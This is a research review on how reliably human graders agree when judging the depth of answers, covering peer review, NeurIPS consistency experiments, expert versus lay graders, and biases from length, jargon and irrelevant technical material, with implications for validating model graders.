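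Reviewing a research paper is closer to grading depth, because a reviewer must judge whether the work matters as well as whether it is sound. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The mean intraclass correlation was 0.34 and the mean kappa was 0.17. Roughly a third of the variation in ratings therefore came from differences between manuscripts, and by the Spearman–Brown formula it would take eight such reviewers to reach a reliability of 0.80. Larger studies found less agreement, as did studies that described their rating system. Bornmann and colleagues conclude that reports of high agreement are less credible.

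*Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* uses an alternative to Cohen's kappa and finds that reviewers at a German journal agreed substantially about acceptance, though not about rejection. It argues that peer review's reputation for unreliability is partly due to the choice of statistic. This is a fair criticism of kappa, which can be low for graders who nearly always give the same verdict. But an editor wants reviewers to tell good papers from bad ones, and a low kappa does show when they can't.

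The results for research grants vary more. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* cites single-reviewer reliabilities of 0.19 in the sciences, 0.21 in the humanities and social sciences and 0.23 in medical research, but also cites a study that found 0.80. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports very high agreement in a European Union programme and suggests that this may be partly because the proposals were of high quality. If so, the reviewers may have agreed because the proposals were similar, and their agreement would not show that they could pick out the best.

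The most direct evidence comes from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, which has twice run an experiment in which two separate committees reviewed the same papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the 2021 experiment, which covered 882 papers. The committees reached opposite decisions on 23.0 per cent of them. Random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have conflicted on 35.1 per cent, so kappa was about 0.35. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

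The 2014 experiment was smaller, with 166 papers, but gave much the same result. Agreeing on half of the accepted papers is still better than chance. According to *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), two committees choosing papers at random, at the conference's usual acceptance rate, would agree on only 23.5 per cent of them.

The 2021 committees agreed least, relative to chance, when choosing the very best papers. They recommended 29 and 25 papers for talks or "spotlights", with only 3 in common. If the conference had accepted only these papers, the committees would have agreed on about 95 per cent of decisions, because both would have rejected nearly everything. But they would have disagreed only 8 per cent less often than by chance. The committees also considered how many people a paper would interest, so the choices didn't depend on quality alone. Even so, graders looking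 for the few deepest answers in a large pile will probably agree less, relative to chance, than they do over the whole pile.

Careless reviewing doesn't fully explain these results. When the organisers asked authors to rank their own submissions by scientific contribution, co-authors disagreed about their joint papers around a third of the time. Some of the conflicting decisions were also close. Conflicts fell from 23.0 to 16.0 per cent when Beygelzimer and colleagues counted certain borderline decisions as consistent.

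### Ties

The measured rate of agreement can depend heavily on whether a tie counts as agreeing with a preference. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked two researchers in language processing to rank research proposals, mostly written by competing AI systems, on ten topics the researchers knew. The researchers ranked the proposals for novelty, significance, feasibility, clarity and expected effectiveness, with ties allowed. Ma and colleagues then converted the rankings into choices between pairs. The two researchers agreed exactly in 44.0 per cent of cases, and in another 46.0 per cent one called a tie and the other had a preference.

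In the remaining 10 per cent, they preferred opposite proposals. Agreement is therefore 44 per cent if only exact matches count, 67 per cent if a tie against a preference gets half credit, and 90 per cent if everything except a direct contradiction counts. Hwang and colleagues note that agreement in the Allen Institute's study of research reports similarly rises from 55.0 to 82.9 per cent under a more lenient rule for ties.

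None of these rules is plainly wrong. If the aim is to choose one of two proposals, it does little harm when one grader calls a tie and the other has a slight preference. If the scale is meant to detect small differences in depth, that should count as disagreement. But a lenient rule raises the agreement expected by chance. A grader who called every pair a tie would never contradict anyone, so 90 per cent agreement means little unless we know how often the graders called ties.

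### Asking whether a score is reasonable

A quicker way to check a model grader is to show people its scores and ask whether they look right. Shi, Ma and colleagues did this in *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), using scores for ten research reports on DeepResearch Bench. Five people with research experience read the reports and each marked all 254 scores, together with the model's reasoning, as "reasonable" or "unreasonable". They chose "reasonable" in 1,238 of 1,270 judgements, or 97.5 per cent.

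This is much higher than the agreement in any of the peer review studies, but it is easier for people to accept a score as reasonable than to arrive at the same score independently. Five people who would have given a report 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 might all accept the model's 6, especially after reading a fluent argument for it. Asking people for their own scores before showing them the model's would have revealed any such disagreement, but nobody did this.

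Another reason for doubt is that people rarely objected to the same score. The 32 "unreasonable" marks were spread over 29 scores. If some scores had been obviously wrong, several people should have noticed. Perhaps none was wrong, or perhaps the readers weren't checking closely. Including a few deliberately wrong scores would have helped to show which.

Shi and colleagues also report agreement among the five people of 0.95 on a statistic called Gwet's AC1. Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected measure for several graders, is between 0.02 and 0.07 on the same counts. Raw agreement is about 95 per cent in both cases, but the two statistics estimate chance agreement differently. For Fleiss' kappa it is about 95 per cent, the rate at which two people would agree if each said "reasonable" at random 97.5 per cent of the time. For AC1 it is 2 × 0.975 × 0.025, or about 5 per cent, so AC1 is high when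 people nearly always give the same answer. The low kappa matters more for testing the grader, because it shows that the five people did not agree on which scores were bad.

An answer often has more than one reasonable score. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, suggest asking graders to select every rating they consider reasonable. If Anna would accept a 6 or a 7 and Ben a 7 or an 8, asking each for one score might produce a 6 and an 8, although both would accept a 7. Guerdan and colleagues distinguish this arbitrary choice between reasonable options from lapses of attention and from real differences of interpretation. Their method allows for uncertainty, and the graders remain independent as long as they choose their ratings before seeing anyone else's.

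### Rating critiques of arguments

Graders should find it hard to agree on philosophical arguments, because nobody can look up the right answer. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) deal with this in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* by rating critiques of a position instead of the position itself. They reason that people who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree on which objections to it are good. The dataset has 951 rated critiques of 442 positions, on subjects such as ethics, decision theory, politics and AI safety.

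One position is that facts alone can establish a moral duty. Its example is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this critique overall scores of 0.00, 0.00 and 0.05, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. Another critique is that the second premise is the moral one, since it implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. The same raters gave it 0.95, 1.00 and 1.00. The raters easily told the two critiques apart, even though both look alike and use much the same vocabulary.

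Each critique receives seven scores from 0 to 1:

- Centrality is how badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false.
- Strength is how far the critique refutes those claims.
- Correctness is the proportion of the critique that is true.
- Clarity is how well a careful reader can pin down its meaning.
- Dead weight is how much of it contributes nothing to the argument.
- Single issue is how far it keeps to one point.
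- Overall is how good the critique is, all things considered.

Raters multiply strength by centrality to get a starting overall score, then adjust it for insight, clarity, errors and padding. The product represents how much of the position the critique refutes. If the product is 0.25, someone fully convinced by the position should become about 25 per cent less confident in it.

Cooper and colleagues multiply the centrality and strength scores because raters often can't tell how to divide a critique's merit between them. Suppose a critique shows that a voting system fails some test, but wrongly describes the test as extremely important. A rater who thinks the critique targets the claim "this system passes every important test" will give it high centrality and low strength. A rater who thinks it targets "this system passes this test" will give it low centrality and high strength.

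Raters can give very different scores for centrality and strength and still nearly agree once the two are multiplied. One example is a critique of approval voting, in which people can vote for as many candidates as they like. One rater gave the critique 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, and another gave it 0.34 and 0.94. The products are 0.34 and 0.32, and both raters gave the critique 0.35 overall.

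Cooper and colleagues measure the distance between two sets of ratings with a weighted average of the absolute differences, which they call a loss. The overall score has a weight of 50 per cent, the product of strength and centrality 20 per cent, clarity and correctness 10 per cent each, and dead weight and single issue 5 per cent each. If a human rater finds a critique too unclear, only the overall score and clarity count. A loss of 0 means the ratings are identical, and a loss of 0.10 means they differ by about a tenth of the scale.

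They then tested the ratings on 52 critiques of 19 positions. Four people rated all of them, a fifth rated the first 43 and a sixth the first 23, without seeing each other's scores. The raters then discussed their disagreements for 7 to 8 hours over two meetings, and further in writing. They were told to change a score only because of the arguments, never just because other people disagreed.

The raters' average losses against the final average rating ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and from 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards. On the critiques that everyone rated, the range was 0.064–0.149 before and 0.044–0.065 after. Most large disagreements shrank until no two raters were more than 0.3 apart, including one over a critique whose conclusion the raters disagreed about. This supports the idea that people can agree about an argument without agreeing about its conclusion.

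These losses are not directly comparable with the kappas for peer review, because they aren't corrected for chance. The final average also includes each rater's own final scores, which makes the losses look smaller. Comparing raters directly gives larger losses, with three raters in the wider dataset averaging between 0.139 and 0.159 against Emery Cooper's first ratings. Four of the six people in the test had also created the dataset, so outsiders using the same rubric might agree less.

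Three disagreements stayed large. In one, the raters read a text differently and continued to find each other's readings implausible.

Another critique concerned the claim that lack of money does not make anyone less free, because only interference by other people can do that. Its argument is that if one person is born without legs and another has their legs removed at birth by their government, it is odd to call only the second person unfree to walk. The raters disagreed about how convincing this comparison was, and their published overall scores range from 0.35 to 0.78.

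The last example was about a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, by relocating households if necessary. The critique was that people have a right to choose where they live. The raters disagreed about whether someone making the proposal would already have taken this into account, and their scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70.

Differences of interpretation were the most persistent cause of disagreement across the dataset. Sometimes the position's main conclusion was unclear. Sometimes a critique only hinted at a good objection that the rater already knew, and raters differed over how much credit to give it. The same thing could easily happen with the mirror question. If an answer consisted only of "it depends on how you turn round", a grader who knew the full explanation might read it into those words, while another might think they explain nothing.

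Raters also differed over how much background knowledge to assume and how much detail a refutation needs. Disagreements about correctness often came from poor estimates of how much of a critique was true, and discussion usually settled them quickly. Between about 0.2 and 0.8 on the strength scale, raters sometimes differed by up to 0.3 and could find no concrete reason, though differences near the ends of the scale usually had one. A single rater's score of 0.45 is therefore weak evidence that a critique is stronger than one scored 0.40.

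### Whether discussion brings out the truth

When graders' scores move closer together after a discussion, the scores may have become more accurate, or the graders may have given way to whoever was most confident or persistent. The group's agreement figures would look the same in either case. One way to tell is to have two groups discuss the same work separately. If discussion brings out the merits of the work, the two groups' scores should move closer to each other.

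In peer review, discussion among reviewers generally doesn't make scores more reliable. *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions* summarises earlier studies in which discussion raised agreement within each group but not between groups, where it often lowered agreement. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* describes a similar pattern in earlier research on grant panels, where discussion reduced disagreement without making the final score more reliable. Discussion may also have little effect on funding decisions. According to *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion*, some studies estimate that it changes whether a proposal qualifies for funding in only 10 to 13 per cent of cases.

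In the NeurIPS experiment, the correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.575 when authors first saw the reviews, and 0.586 after the authors had replied and the reviewers had discussed the papers. The replies and discussion barely improved the scores' reliability.

The discussions among Cooper and colleagues may have helped more, because the raters had hours to examine a small number of short texts and were told not to give way without a reason. They corrected some plain errors, such as miscounting the false claims in a critique. They also left three disagreements unresolved, which would have been less likely if they were simply conforming.

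Before the meetings, Cooper rechecked most of her ratings without seeing the other people's. She could see scores from language models but found them of little help. Her average loss against the eventual group average fell from 0.123 to 0.077. Most of her movement towards the group's view therefore happened before she had heard it, so conformity cannot explain that part. This also suggests that asking graders to recheck their own scores could achieve much of what a long meeting does.

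But all six raters took part in the same discussions, so their test can't show whether another group would have reached the same scores. To find out, the raters could split into two groups of three, discuss the critiques separately and compare the groups' averages before and after the discussions.

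## Choosing graders with the right expertise

A measure of agreement describes a particular set of graders. Another set could agree among themselves just as well and still give quite different grades. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) shows how different the grades can be, using SummEval, a collection of 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers (people paid to do small online tasks) had the same instructions and rated every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance.

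Both panels were reliable. For coherence, the experts' average rating had a reliability of 0.79 and the crowdworkers' average 0.83. But the two averages were almost uncorrelated, with correlations between 0.006 and 0.072 on the four qualities. A model grader could therefore seem good or bad depending on which panel it was compared with. The largest model Narayanan tried, Qwen2.5-32B, had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowdworkers. The smallest, one sixty-fourth the size, reached only 0.13 with the experts, but no model got above 0.06 with the crowdworkers.

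It is unclear what the crowdworkers agreed about. Differences between the 16 summarising systems explained about 1 per cent of the variation in their ratings, no more than chance would produce, and the length of the summary also explained very little. In the experts' ratings, the system explained between 18 and 34 per cent. Narayanan doesn't claim that the experts were right, and it was easier for them to agree because they could see one another's earlier scores in their second round of rating. But anyone who had used the crowdworkers' ratings to find the best system would have learned nothing, and couldn't have detected the problem from the reliability figures.

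### Experts, students and novices

Jones and Alcock, in *Peer assessment without assessment criteria*, compared graders at three levels of competence on the same work. They gave first-year mathematics students 15 minutes to describe a function of two variables in terms of limits, continuity and partial derivatives. The function is 0 when x is negative. Otherwise, it is x² if y is zero or more, and −x if y is negative. A student who understands continuity can see that the function is discontinuous, because its value is 1 at the point (1, 0) but about −1 just below it.

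Three groups then judged 168 of the answers in pairs without a rubric, choosing the answer in each pair that showed better conceptual understanding. The experts were mathematics lecturers and postgraduates, the peers were the students themselves, and the novices were nine social science postgraduates who had never studied calculus. When Jones and Alcock split the experts into two subgroups, the subgroups' scores correlated at 0.86. Scores from the two halves of the student group correlated at 0.72. The experts' scores correlated at 0.77 with the students' scores and at 0.64 with the novices'.

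The novices did much better than Jones and Alcock had expected, and the comparison with the students may understate how well the novices did. The students' figure seems to combine both halves of their group, and so to rest on twice as many judgements as the novices' figure. With the same number of judgements, the students would probably have reached about 0.71.

Length is part of the explanation. Jones and Alcock used the file size of each scanned answer as a crude measure of its length, and file size correlated at 0.45 with both the experts' scores and the novices'. But if we treat all these figures as ordinary correlations, the novices' scores should still correlate with the experts' at about 0.55 among answers of the same file size. Neatness and layout may account for some of the rest. When Jones and Alcock interviewed some of the judges, the novices justified their choices by presentation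 alone, while the experts also talked about the mathematics.

People with no knowledge of a subject can rank an ordinary set of answers roughly correctly by relying on confounds such as length. This would stop working if every student wrote long, tidy answers, as language models already do on any subject.

Graders can also share a misconception. One student found that at least half of the answers they read wrongly said the function was continuous everywhere, and the people who wrote those answers would presumably mark a correct answer wrong. Adding graders makes this kind of error more likely. Suppose each grader has a 40 per cent chance of picking the better of two answers because most of them have the same misconception. A majority of three independent graders will be right 35 per cent of the time, and a majority of 25 only about 15 per cent. The students' fairly high correlation with the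 experts suggests that most comparisons didn't depend on this mistake, but some of the most important ones may have.

### Explanations that sound scientific

Novices could also misgrade an answer because it contains impressive material that they can't evaluate. The psychologist Deena Weisberg and colleagues tested this in 2008. *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) describes their experiment and reports a repeat of it. Participants read about a psychological finding and rated an explanation of it. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking another person's point of view and so project their own knowledge onto others. The bad explanation was that people make more mistakes when judging what others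 know than when judging what they know themselves, which only restates the finding.

Some participants read versions that also mentioned brain scans and the circuitry of the frontal lobe, which added nothing to the explanation. This irrelevant neuroscience raised the ratings that 81 novices and 22 neuroscience students gave to bad explanations. It did not raise the ratings that 48 experts gave, and they were less satisfied with good explanations that included it.

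Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin, covering 60 experiments and 13,800 participants, that found the effect on laypeople to be mild. They also cite several studies that found that the extra length of the text does not explain the effect, including *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, a 2015 follow-up by Weisberg and two colleagues.

Väth and colleagues ran their own version online with 430 people, from those without a high school diploma to those with a post in neuroscience or a related field. People with less expertise were again more impressed by irrelevant neuroscience. But experts were not detectably better than others at telling good explanations from bad ones. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants gave good explanations an average of 0.89 and bad ones 0.20. Some experts with years in academia gave a 2 or a 3 to an explanation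 that only repeated the result.

Väth and colleagues suggest that experts may overestimate how well they understand their own field. They didn't test this, and more mundane explanations are possible. Only 84 participants had a doctorate or a post in the field, and a neuroscientist is not necessarily an expert on why people misjudge each other's knowledge. An earlier study they cite, by Hopkins and colleagues, found a much larger gap between experts' ratings of good explanations (1.53) and bad ones (−0.66). Still, a grader who isn't swayed by jargon can fail to notice that an answer explains nothing.

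Expertise outside the topic can protect a grader from being misled. In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to rate the research behind two published abstracts from 0 to 100. One was about food-sharing among foragers on islands in the Torres Strait, and the other was about the job prospects of former prisoners. Eriksson added a sentence about a mathematical model of "sequential effects", with an equation, to one randomly chosen abstract. The sentence came from an unrelated paper on reaction times and made no sense in either abstract.

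| Field of degree | Participants | Average advantage of the abstract with the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |

The abstracts came from anthropology and sociology, so the social scientists were closer to the subject than the engineers. But the equation impressed people in the humanities and social sciences and not those in mathematics, science and technology. Experience of reading research didn't help either, since the effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 papers as among those who had read 10 to 100.

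Eriksson points out that the groups may differ in more than mathematical training. Participants also reported their own qualifications, and they were paid 50 cents for about five minutes' work, so few can have read closely. The medical group is too small to support any conclusion. Even so, the experiment suggests that a panel of graders should include someone who understands each kind of technical material in the answers. A panel grading answers about voting systems, for example, might need a mathematician as well as political scientists. Failing that, the graders should at least be allowed to ignore equations that none of them can follow.

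### Recognising an answer better than one's own

The psychologist David Dunning has a more general argument for expert graders. People often need the same knowledge to recognise a good answer as to give one, so those who lack it will also fail to see what they lack. In *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), Justin Kruger and Dunning tested students on logic, grammar and humour, and the students with the lowest scores thought they had done better than average. Some weeks after the grammar test, students came back and graded other people's tests. The weakest students graded less accurately than the strongest, and seeing better work did not lower their opinion of their own.

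This implies that graders can't recognize when an answer is above their own level, like the physics teacher who mistakes answer A for an evasion. Such a grader can still tell a muddled account of reflection from a clear one, but will see any improvement on their own view as a mistake.

Critics have mostly attacked the evidence about how people rate themselves. Suppose all students guess that they are at the 65th percentile, whatever their ability. The bottom quarter, whose true average is about the 12th percentile, will then overestimate themselves by more than 50 points, and the top quarter will underestimate themselves by more than 20. People who know little about their rank and think they are a bit above average can produce this pattern, even if the unskilled have no special blindness. Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller made a similar objection in 2002. Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski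 argued in 2020, using data on intelligence, that the pattern is mostly a statistical artefact.

This is a good objection to the claim about self-knowledge, but it does little to weaken the claim about grading. People could misjudge their own rank for purely statistical reasons and still be bad at grading answers they could not have written.

A better objection to the claim about grading is that people can often recognise a good answer they could never have produced. Few people would think of the head-over-heels turn in front of the mirror, but most who read about it can see the point. Jones and Alcock's novices could not have answered the calculus question, but the scores from their grading still correlated with the experts' at 0.64.

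Dunning's argument is therefore too strong as a general rule, but it is plausible for answers whose merit depends on something the grader does not know or believes to be false. It matters most for the few best answers, which have little effect on a correlation across all answers. In Jones and Alcock's study, the software sometimes accidentally showed students their own answer next to somebody else's, and in all 29 cases they chose their own. They may have failed to recognise better work, but they may also just have wanted to win, so this result doesn't support Dunning's argument.

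### Lay graders and AI answers

Comparisons of lay and expert graders on AI answers are still rare, and most don't measure depth. The closest recent one is about emotional support. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, had GPT-5.6 reply to Reddit posts about people's troubles. It replied to each post three times, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. Graders then checked whether each reply soothed the writer, offered another way to see the situation ("reframe"), or agreed with the writer's account of what had happened and who was to blame ("endorse").

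Two people with clinical training graded 60 of the replies. A group of 94 American adults without clinical training graded those 60 and 30 others, with about three of these lay graders per reply. When both trained graders had found a type of endorsement in a reply, a majority of its lay graders found it too in only 18 of 30 cases (60 per cent). The equivalent figures were 86 per cent for soothing and 67 per cent for reframing. The lay graders also thought the friend and the therapist were about equally helpful, although the friend endorsed more and reframed less across the full set of replies.

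This suggests that lay graders can tell whether a reply is comforting but often miss whether it implicitly accepts a one-sided story. The sample is small, so the 60 per cent figure could plausibly be anywhere from 42 to 75. The trained graders also had trouble judging endorsement. Their agreement, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, was only 0.40 for endorsement, compared with 0.80 for soothing. The 30 cases are those on which both trained graders agreed. These were probably the more obvious ones, so lay graders may miss even more of the subtle cases.

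An older study shows that experts can also disagree with model graders about specialised answers. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to choose between pairs of AI answers in their fields. The dietitians agreed with the model graders of the time in 68 per cent of cases and the psychologists in 64 per cent, where random choices would have produced 50 per cent agreement. Chi and colleagues' newer model graders, Qwen 3.8 Max and Claude Sonnet 5, did fairly well by comparison. Their scores agreed with the average of the two trained graders at kappas between 0.63 and 0.72, compared with 0.41 to 0.53 for the lay graders' averages.

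### Near-experts and deep experts

Most teams will find near-experts, who are trained in the general field, more easily than deep experts, who work on the very question asked. Hwang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI tested whether the difference matters. They hired five graders through a freelancing site, four with doctorates and one with a master's degree. Four specialised in computer science and one in mathematics. The graders compared research reports by AI systems in sets of three.

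The study had three settings:

- In the first, the graders received 200 computer science questions at random. Two people graded every set of reports.
- In the second, the four computer scientists each chose five questions within or near their own field. Hwang and colleagues call this the near-expert setting.
- In the third, all five graders wrote five questions each on topics they knew intimately, ideally from their own research, and graded the reports that answered them. This is the deep-expert setting.

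Hwang and colleagues compared the graders' choices with scores from a model grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model scored each report on four qualities: how many of the necessary points the report covered, how much of it was relevant, how many of its claims their citations fully supported ("citation recall"), and how many of its citations supported the claims attached to them ("citation precision"). In the second and third settings, the human graders also rated the reports on these qualities before giving their overall preference.

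In the first setting, the two human graders agreed in 55.0 per cent of comparisons, and the model's overall score agreed with them in 51.6 per cent. The next table gives the results for the other two settings. Tau is a correlation between rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The first row compares the graders' overall preferences with the model's overall score, and the other rows compare their ratings with the model's scores for the same qualities.

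| Human judgement | Near-experts: agreement | Near-experts: tau | Deep experts: agreement | Deep experts: tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | 65.0% | 0.50 | 57.3% | 0.25 |
| Average of the four ratings | 66.7% | 0.42 | 58.7% | 0.33 |
| Coverage | 58.3% | 0.49 | 60.0% | 0.21 |
| Relevance | 43.3% | 0.26 | 54.7% | 0.23 |
| Citation precision | 50.0% | 0.32 | 50.7% | 0.27 |
| Citation recall | 63.3% | 0.59 | 53.3% | 0.43 |

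Hwang and colleagues conclude that the model can estimate how a general researcher would judge a report but can't yet judge like a deep expert. All six values of tau are lower for the deep experts, which fits this conclusion. The percentages are more mixed, and agreement about relevance was higher with the deep experts.

The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The 65.0 per cent is 39 comparisons out of 60, and the 57.3 per cent is 43 out of 75. With samples this small, the margin of error on the difference is about 16 points either way, twice the difference. The true margin is wider, because the comparisons came in groups of three from the same question and all came from five people.

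The questions also differed between the two settings, which could explain the lower agreement. A specialist's question about their own research may be harder for a model to grade, whoever the human grader is. Falcon also replaced Elicit as one of the systems that wrote the reports. This probably doesn't explain the lower agreement, since Elicit's reports caused a lot of the disagreement in the first setting, and leaving them out raised the model's agreement with the graders from 51.6 to 58.9 per cent.

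Lower expertise can't fully explain why graders agreed with the model, because they agreed with it least in the first setting, where their expertise matched the questions least. They may have agreed more in the later settings because having just rated each report on the model's own four criteria pulled their preferences towards the model's.

Even if deep experts agree less with the model, they may not be the better graders. Only one person graded each set of reports in the second and third settings, so nobody knows whether two deep experts would have agreed with each other. If two deep experts and a near-expert graded the same reports, researchers could compare the deep experts' grades with each other and with the near-expert's.

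A follow-up experiment gives better evidence that expertise changes how people grade. Hwang and colleagues returned to 20 reports with strong disagreements and showed the graders 151 passages whose relevance they and the model had judged differently. The graders also saw the model's reasons where it had given any. They could keep their own judgement, switch to the model's, or call the difference subjective. In both settings they kept their own judgement only about 15 to 17 per cent of the time. But near-experts switched to the model's judgement more often, while deep experts were more likely to call the difference subjective.

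A near-expert who switches after seeing the model's explanation may improve the grade by learning why a passage is relevant, or worsen it by accepting a confident but wrong explanation. The experiment doesn't show which happened because nobody established which judgement was correct. Still, the switching is another reason for graders, especially near-experts, to record their own grades before they see a model's.

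Choosing graders with deep expertise will not remove disagreement. The five graders gave different weights to the same qualities. One preferred reports that they had rated as relevant and complete, while another cared much more about whether the citations supported the claims. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) argues that researchers need to understand disagreement between experts, not just treat it as a fault to remove from the data. If two specialists disagree because they have different ideas of what matters in a question, averaging their scores will hide that useful information.

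How much expertise a grader needs also depends on how similar the answers are. Hwang and colleagues' graders agreed with each other 73.1 per cent of the time on the two systems furthest apart in quality, and 55.3 per cent of the time on the two best systems.

### Which graders to choose

Graders should be people whose judgement the score is meant to represent. If the score is meant to show what the public finds helpful or easy to follow, the graders should be members of the public rather than professors. If it is meant to show depth, the graders need to know the question well enough to notice when an answer has missed the point.

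A degree is not enough to show that a grader knows the question well, since a physicist may never have thought about the mirror puzzle. A simple test is to ask prospective graders to write down, before they read any answers, what a deep answer would have to explain. They can then grade a few pairs of answers where people who know the question well already agree which answer is deeper. Anyone who consistently prefers the shallower answers shouldn't grade depth on that question, whatever their qualifications.

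Near-experts are the right choice for several common grading jobs. Hwang and colleagues recommend them for checking a model grader meant to judge as a general user would, because a specialist may object to things that a general user wouldn't notice or care about. Near-experts should also be good enough when the answers differ widely in quality and the aim is only to discard the bad ones. They can also apply a checklist written by a deep expert, since checking whether an answer makes a particular connection takes less knowledge than realising that the connection matters. The high agreement in *DRBench Pro* came from annotators with PhD-level training doing this kind of narrow task.

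Deep experts are worth their cost when the answers are close in quality, when the question is specialised, or when a good answer might contradict what most people in the field believe. Hwang and colleagues' graders took about 90 minutes to rate and rank each set of three reports, at an average of $31 an hour, so one grader's opinion on a set cost about $47. A team that can't afford this for every answer could have near-experts grade everything, then send two deep experts the top few answers and any on which the near-experts disagree. It should also send them a random sample of the answers that the near-experts marked down, in case a shared blind spot led the near-experts to mark down the best answer.

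## Separating depth from length, jargon and fluency

Answer B, which is nearly four times as long as answer A, shows how length can mislead a grader, but ignoring length isn't safe either. Suppose a third answer repeats answer A and adds: "Someone who imagined turning head over heels instead would say that mirrors swap up and down." This answer is 50% longer than answer A, and the extra words make it deeper. Similarly, the term "specular reflection" adds no depth to answer B, but the word "axis" could help an answer state exactly which direction a mirror reverses. Correcting for length and vocabulary will therefore usually remove some of the evidence of depth too.

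### Long essays and high marks

The best-known dispute about length concerns the SAT, an American university admissions test that added a 25-minute essay in 2005. Les Perelman, then a director of undergraduate writing at MIT, wrote in the Los Angeles Times' *New SAT* that he could guess an essay's score from its length, even from across a room. Salon (2005) reports that he had reviewed more than 50 sample essays from the College Board, which runs the test. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, the shortest essays, at about 100 words, got the lowest grade of 1, and the longest, at about 400, got the top grade of 6. Perelman thought that grading by length alone would give the right score over 90 per cent of the time.

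Three College Board researchers, Kobrin, Deng and Shaw, replied in *Does Quantity Equal Quality?* They examined 2,820 essays from the test's first three sittings and found a correlation of 0.62 between word count and score. This is a strong relationship, but much weaker than Perelman's claim implies. Total scores ran from 2 to 12, and guessing the average for every essay would typically be wrong by 1.7 points. Knowing the word count reduced the typical error only to about 1.4. One essay of 220 words, well below the average of 290, scored 11.

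Perelman's samples included the set that the College Board used to train graders. These were probably clearer cases than most essays, which may explain the difference between the two results. The training set is also a concern because graders who learn from samples in which length and quality always go together could easily learn to grade by length.

Kobrin and colleagues argue that a pupil needs a certain length to develop a point of view, which graders are supposed to reward. This is a good reason not to treat the whole correlation between length and score as bias. But they had no separate measure of the quality of the reasoning, so they couldn't tell how much of the correlation arose because longer essays were better reasoned. One of their results suggests that appearance mattered. After adjustment for word count, essays that reached a second page averaged 7.2 and those that didn't averaged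 6.5. Large handwriting can push an essay onto a second page without adding any reasoning, though pupils with large handwriting may differ from others in some relevant way.

Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?*, tried to separate length from ability. They analysed 2,389 English essays by secondary-school students in Germany and Switzerland, which trained raters had scored for the TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. They estimated each student's proficiency from school grades, reading and listening tests, and the student's own view of their writing. Proficiency and background variables explained 38 per cent of the variation in scores, and adding word count raised this to 62 per cent. Some of the 24-point increase is probably due to bias towards longer essays. But a listening test measures little of a student's ability to argue, so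 better reasoning in the longer essays may also explain some of the increase.

In a second study, 84 trainee teachers each graded nine essays, chosen so that length was unrelated to the trained raters' scores. The trainees gave the short essays an average of 3.11 out of 5 and the long ones 2.70. The gap was wider among the weakest essays, where short ones averaged 2.33 and long ones 1.49. The trainees may have penalised length or, as Fleckenstein and colleagues acknowledge, the trained raters may have been too generous to long essays. If the raters were too generous, a short essay would have been better than a long one with the same score, and the trainees would have been right to prefer it. A test of length bias that avoids this ambiguity needs texts constructed to be equally good, rather than relying on other graders' scores.

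Experience doesn't seem to remove the effect of length on scores. Fleckenstein and colleagues cite two studies in which experienced raters' scores followed length slightly more closely than novices' scores did. They also cite a sensible suggestion to train graders with long and short examples at every score level.

### Long words, jargon and profound-sounding sentences

Using long words can lower readers' ratings of a writer. Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, took excerpts from six personal statements for graduate school and replaced either a third or all of the nouns, verbs and adjectives with their longest synonyms in Microsoft Word's thesaurus. Seventy-one Stanford students each read one excerpt, decided whether to admit the applicant and said how confident they were. On a scale from −7 to 7, the original excerpts averaged 0.67,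 those with a third of the words replaced −0.17, and those with all of them replaced −2.1.

Automatic replacement can produce clumsy prose, which might itself have lowered the ratings, so Oppenheimer reversed the procedure and replaced the longest words in the abstract of a sociology dissertation with shorter ones. Readers rated the simplified version's author as more intelligent, at 4.80 out of 7 compared with 4.26 for the original, which is the opposite of what we would expect if replacing words simply spoilt a text. Readers also thought more highly of Descartes when they read the simpler of two published translations of a paragraph he wrote, whether or not they knew it was his.

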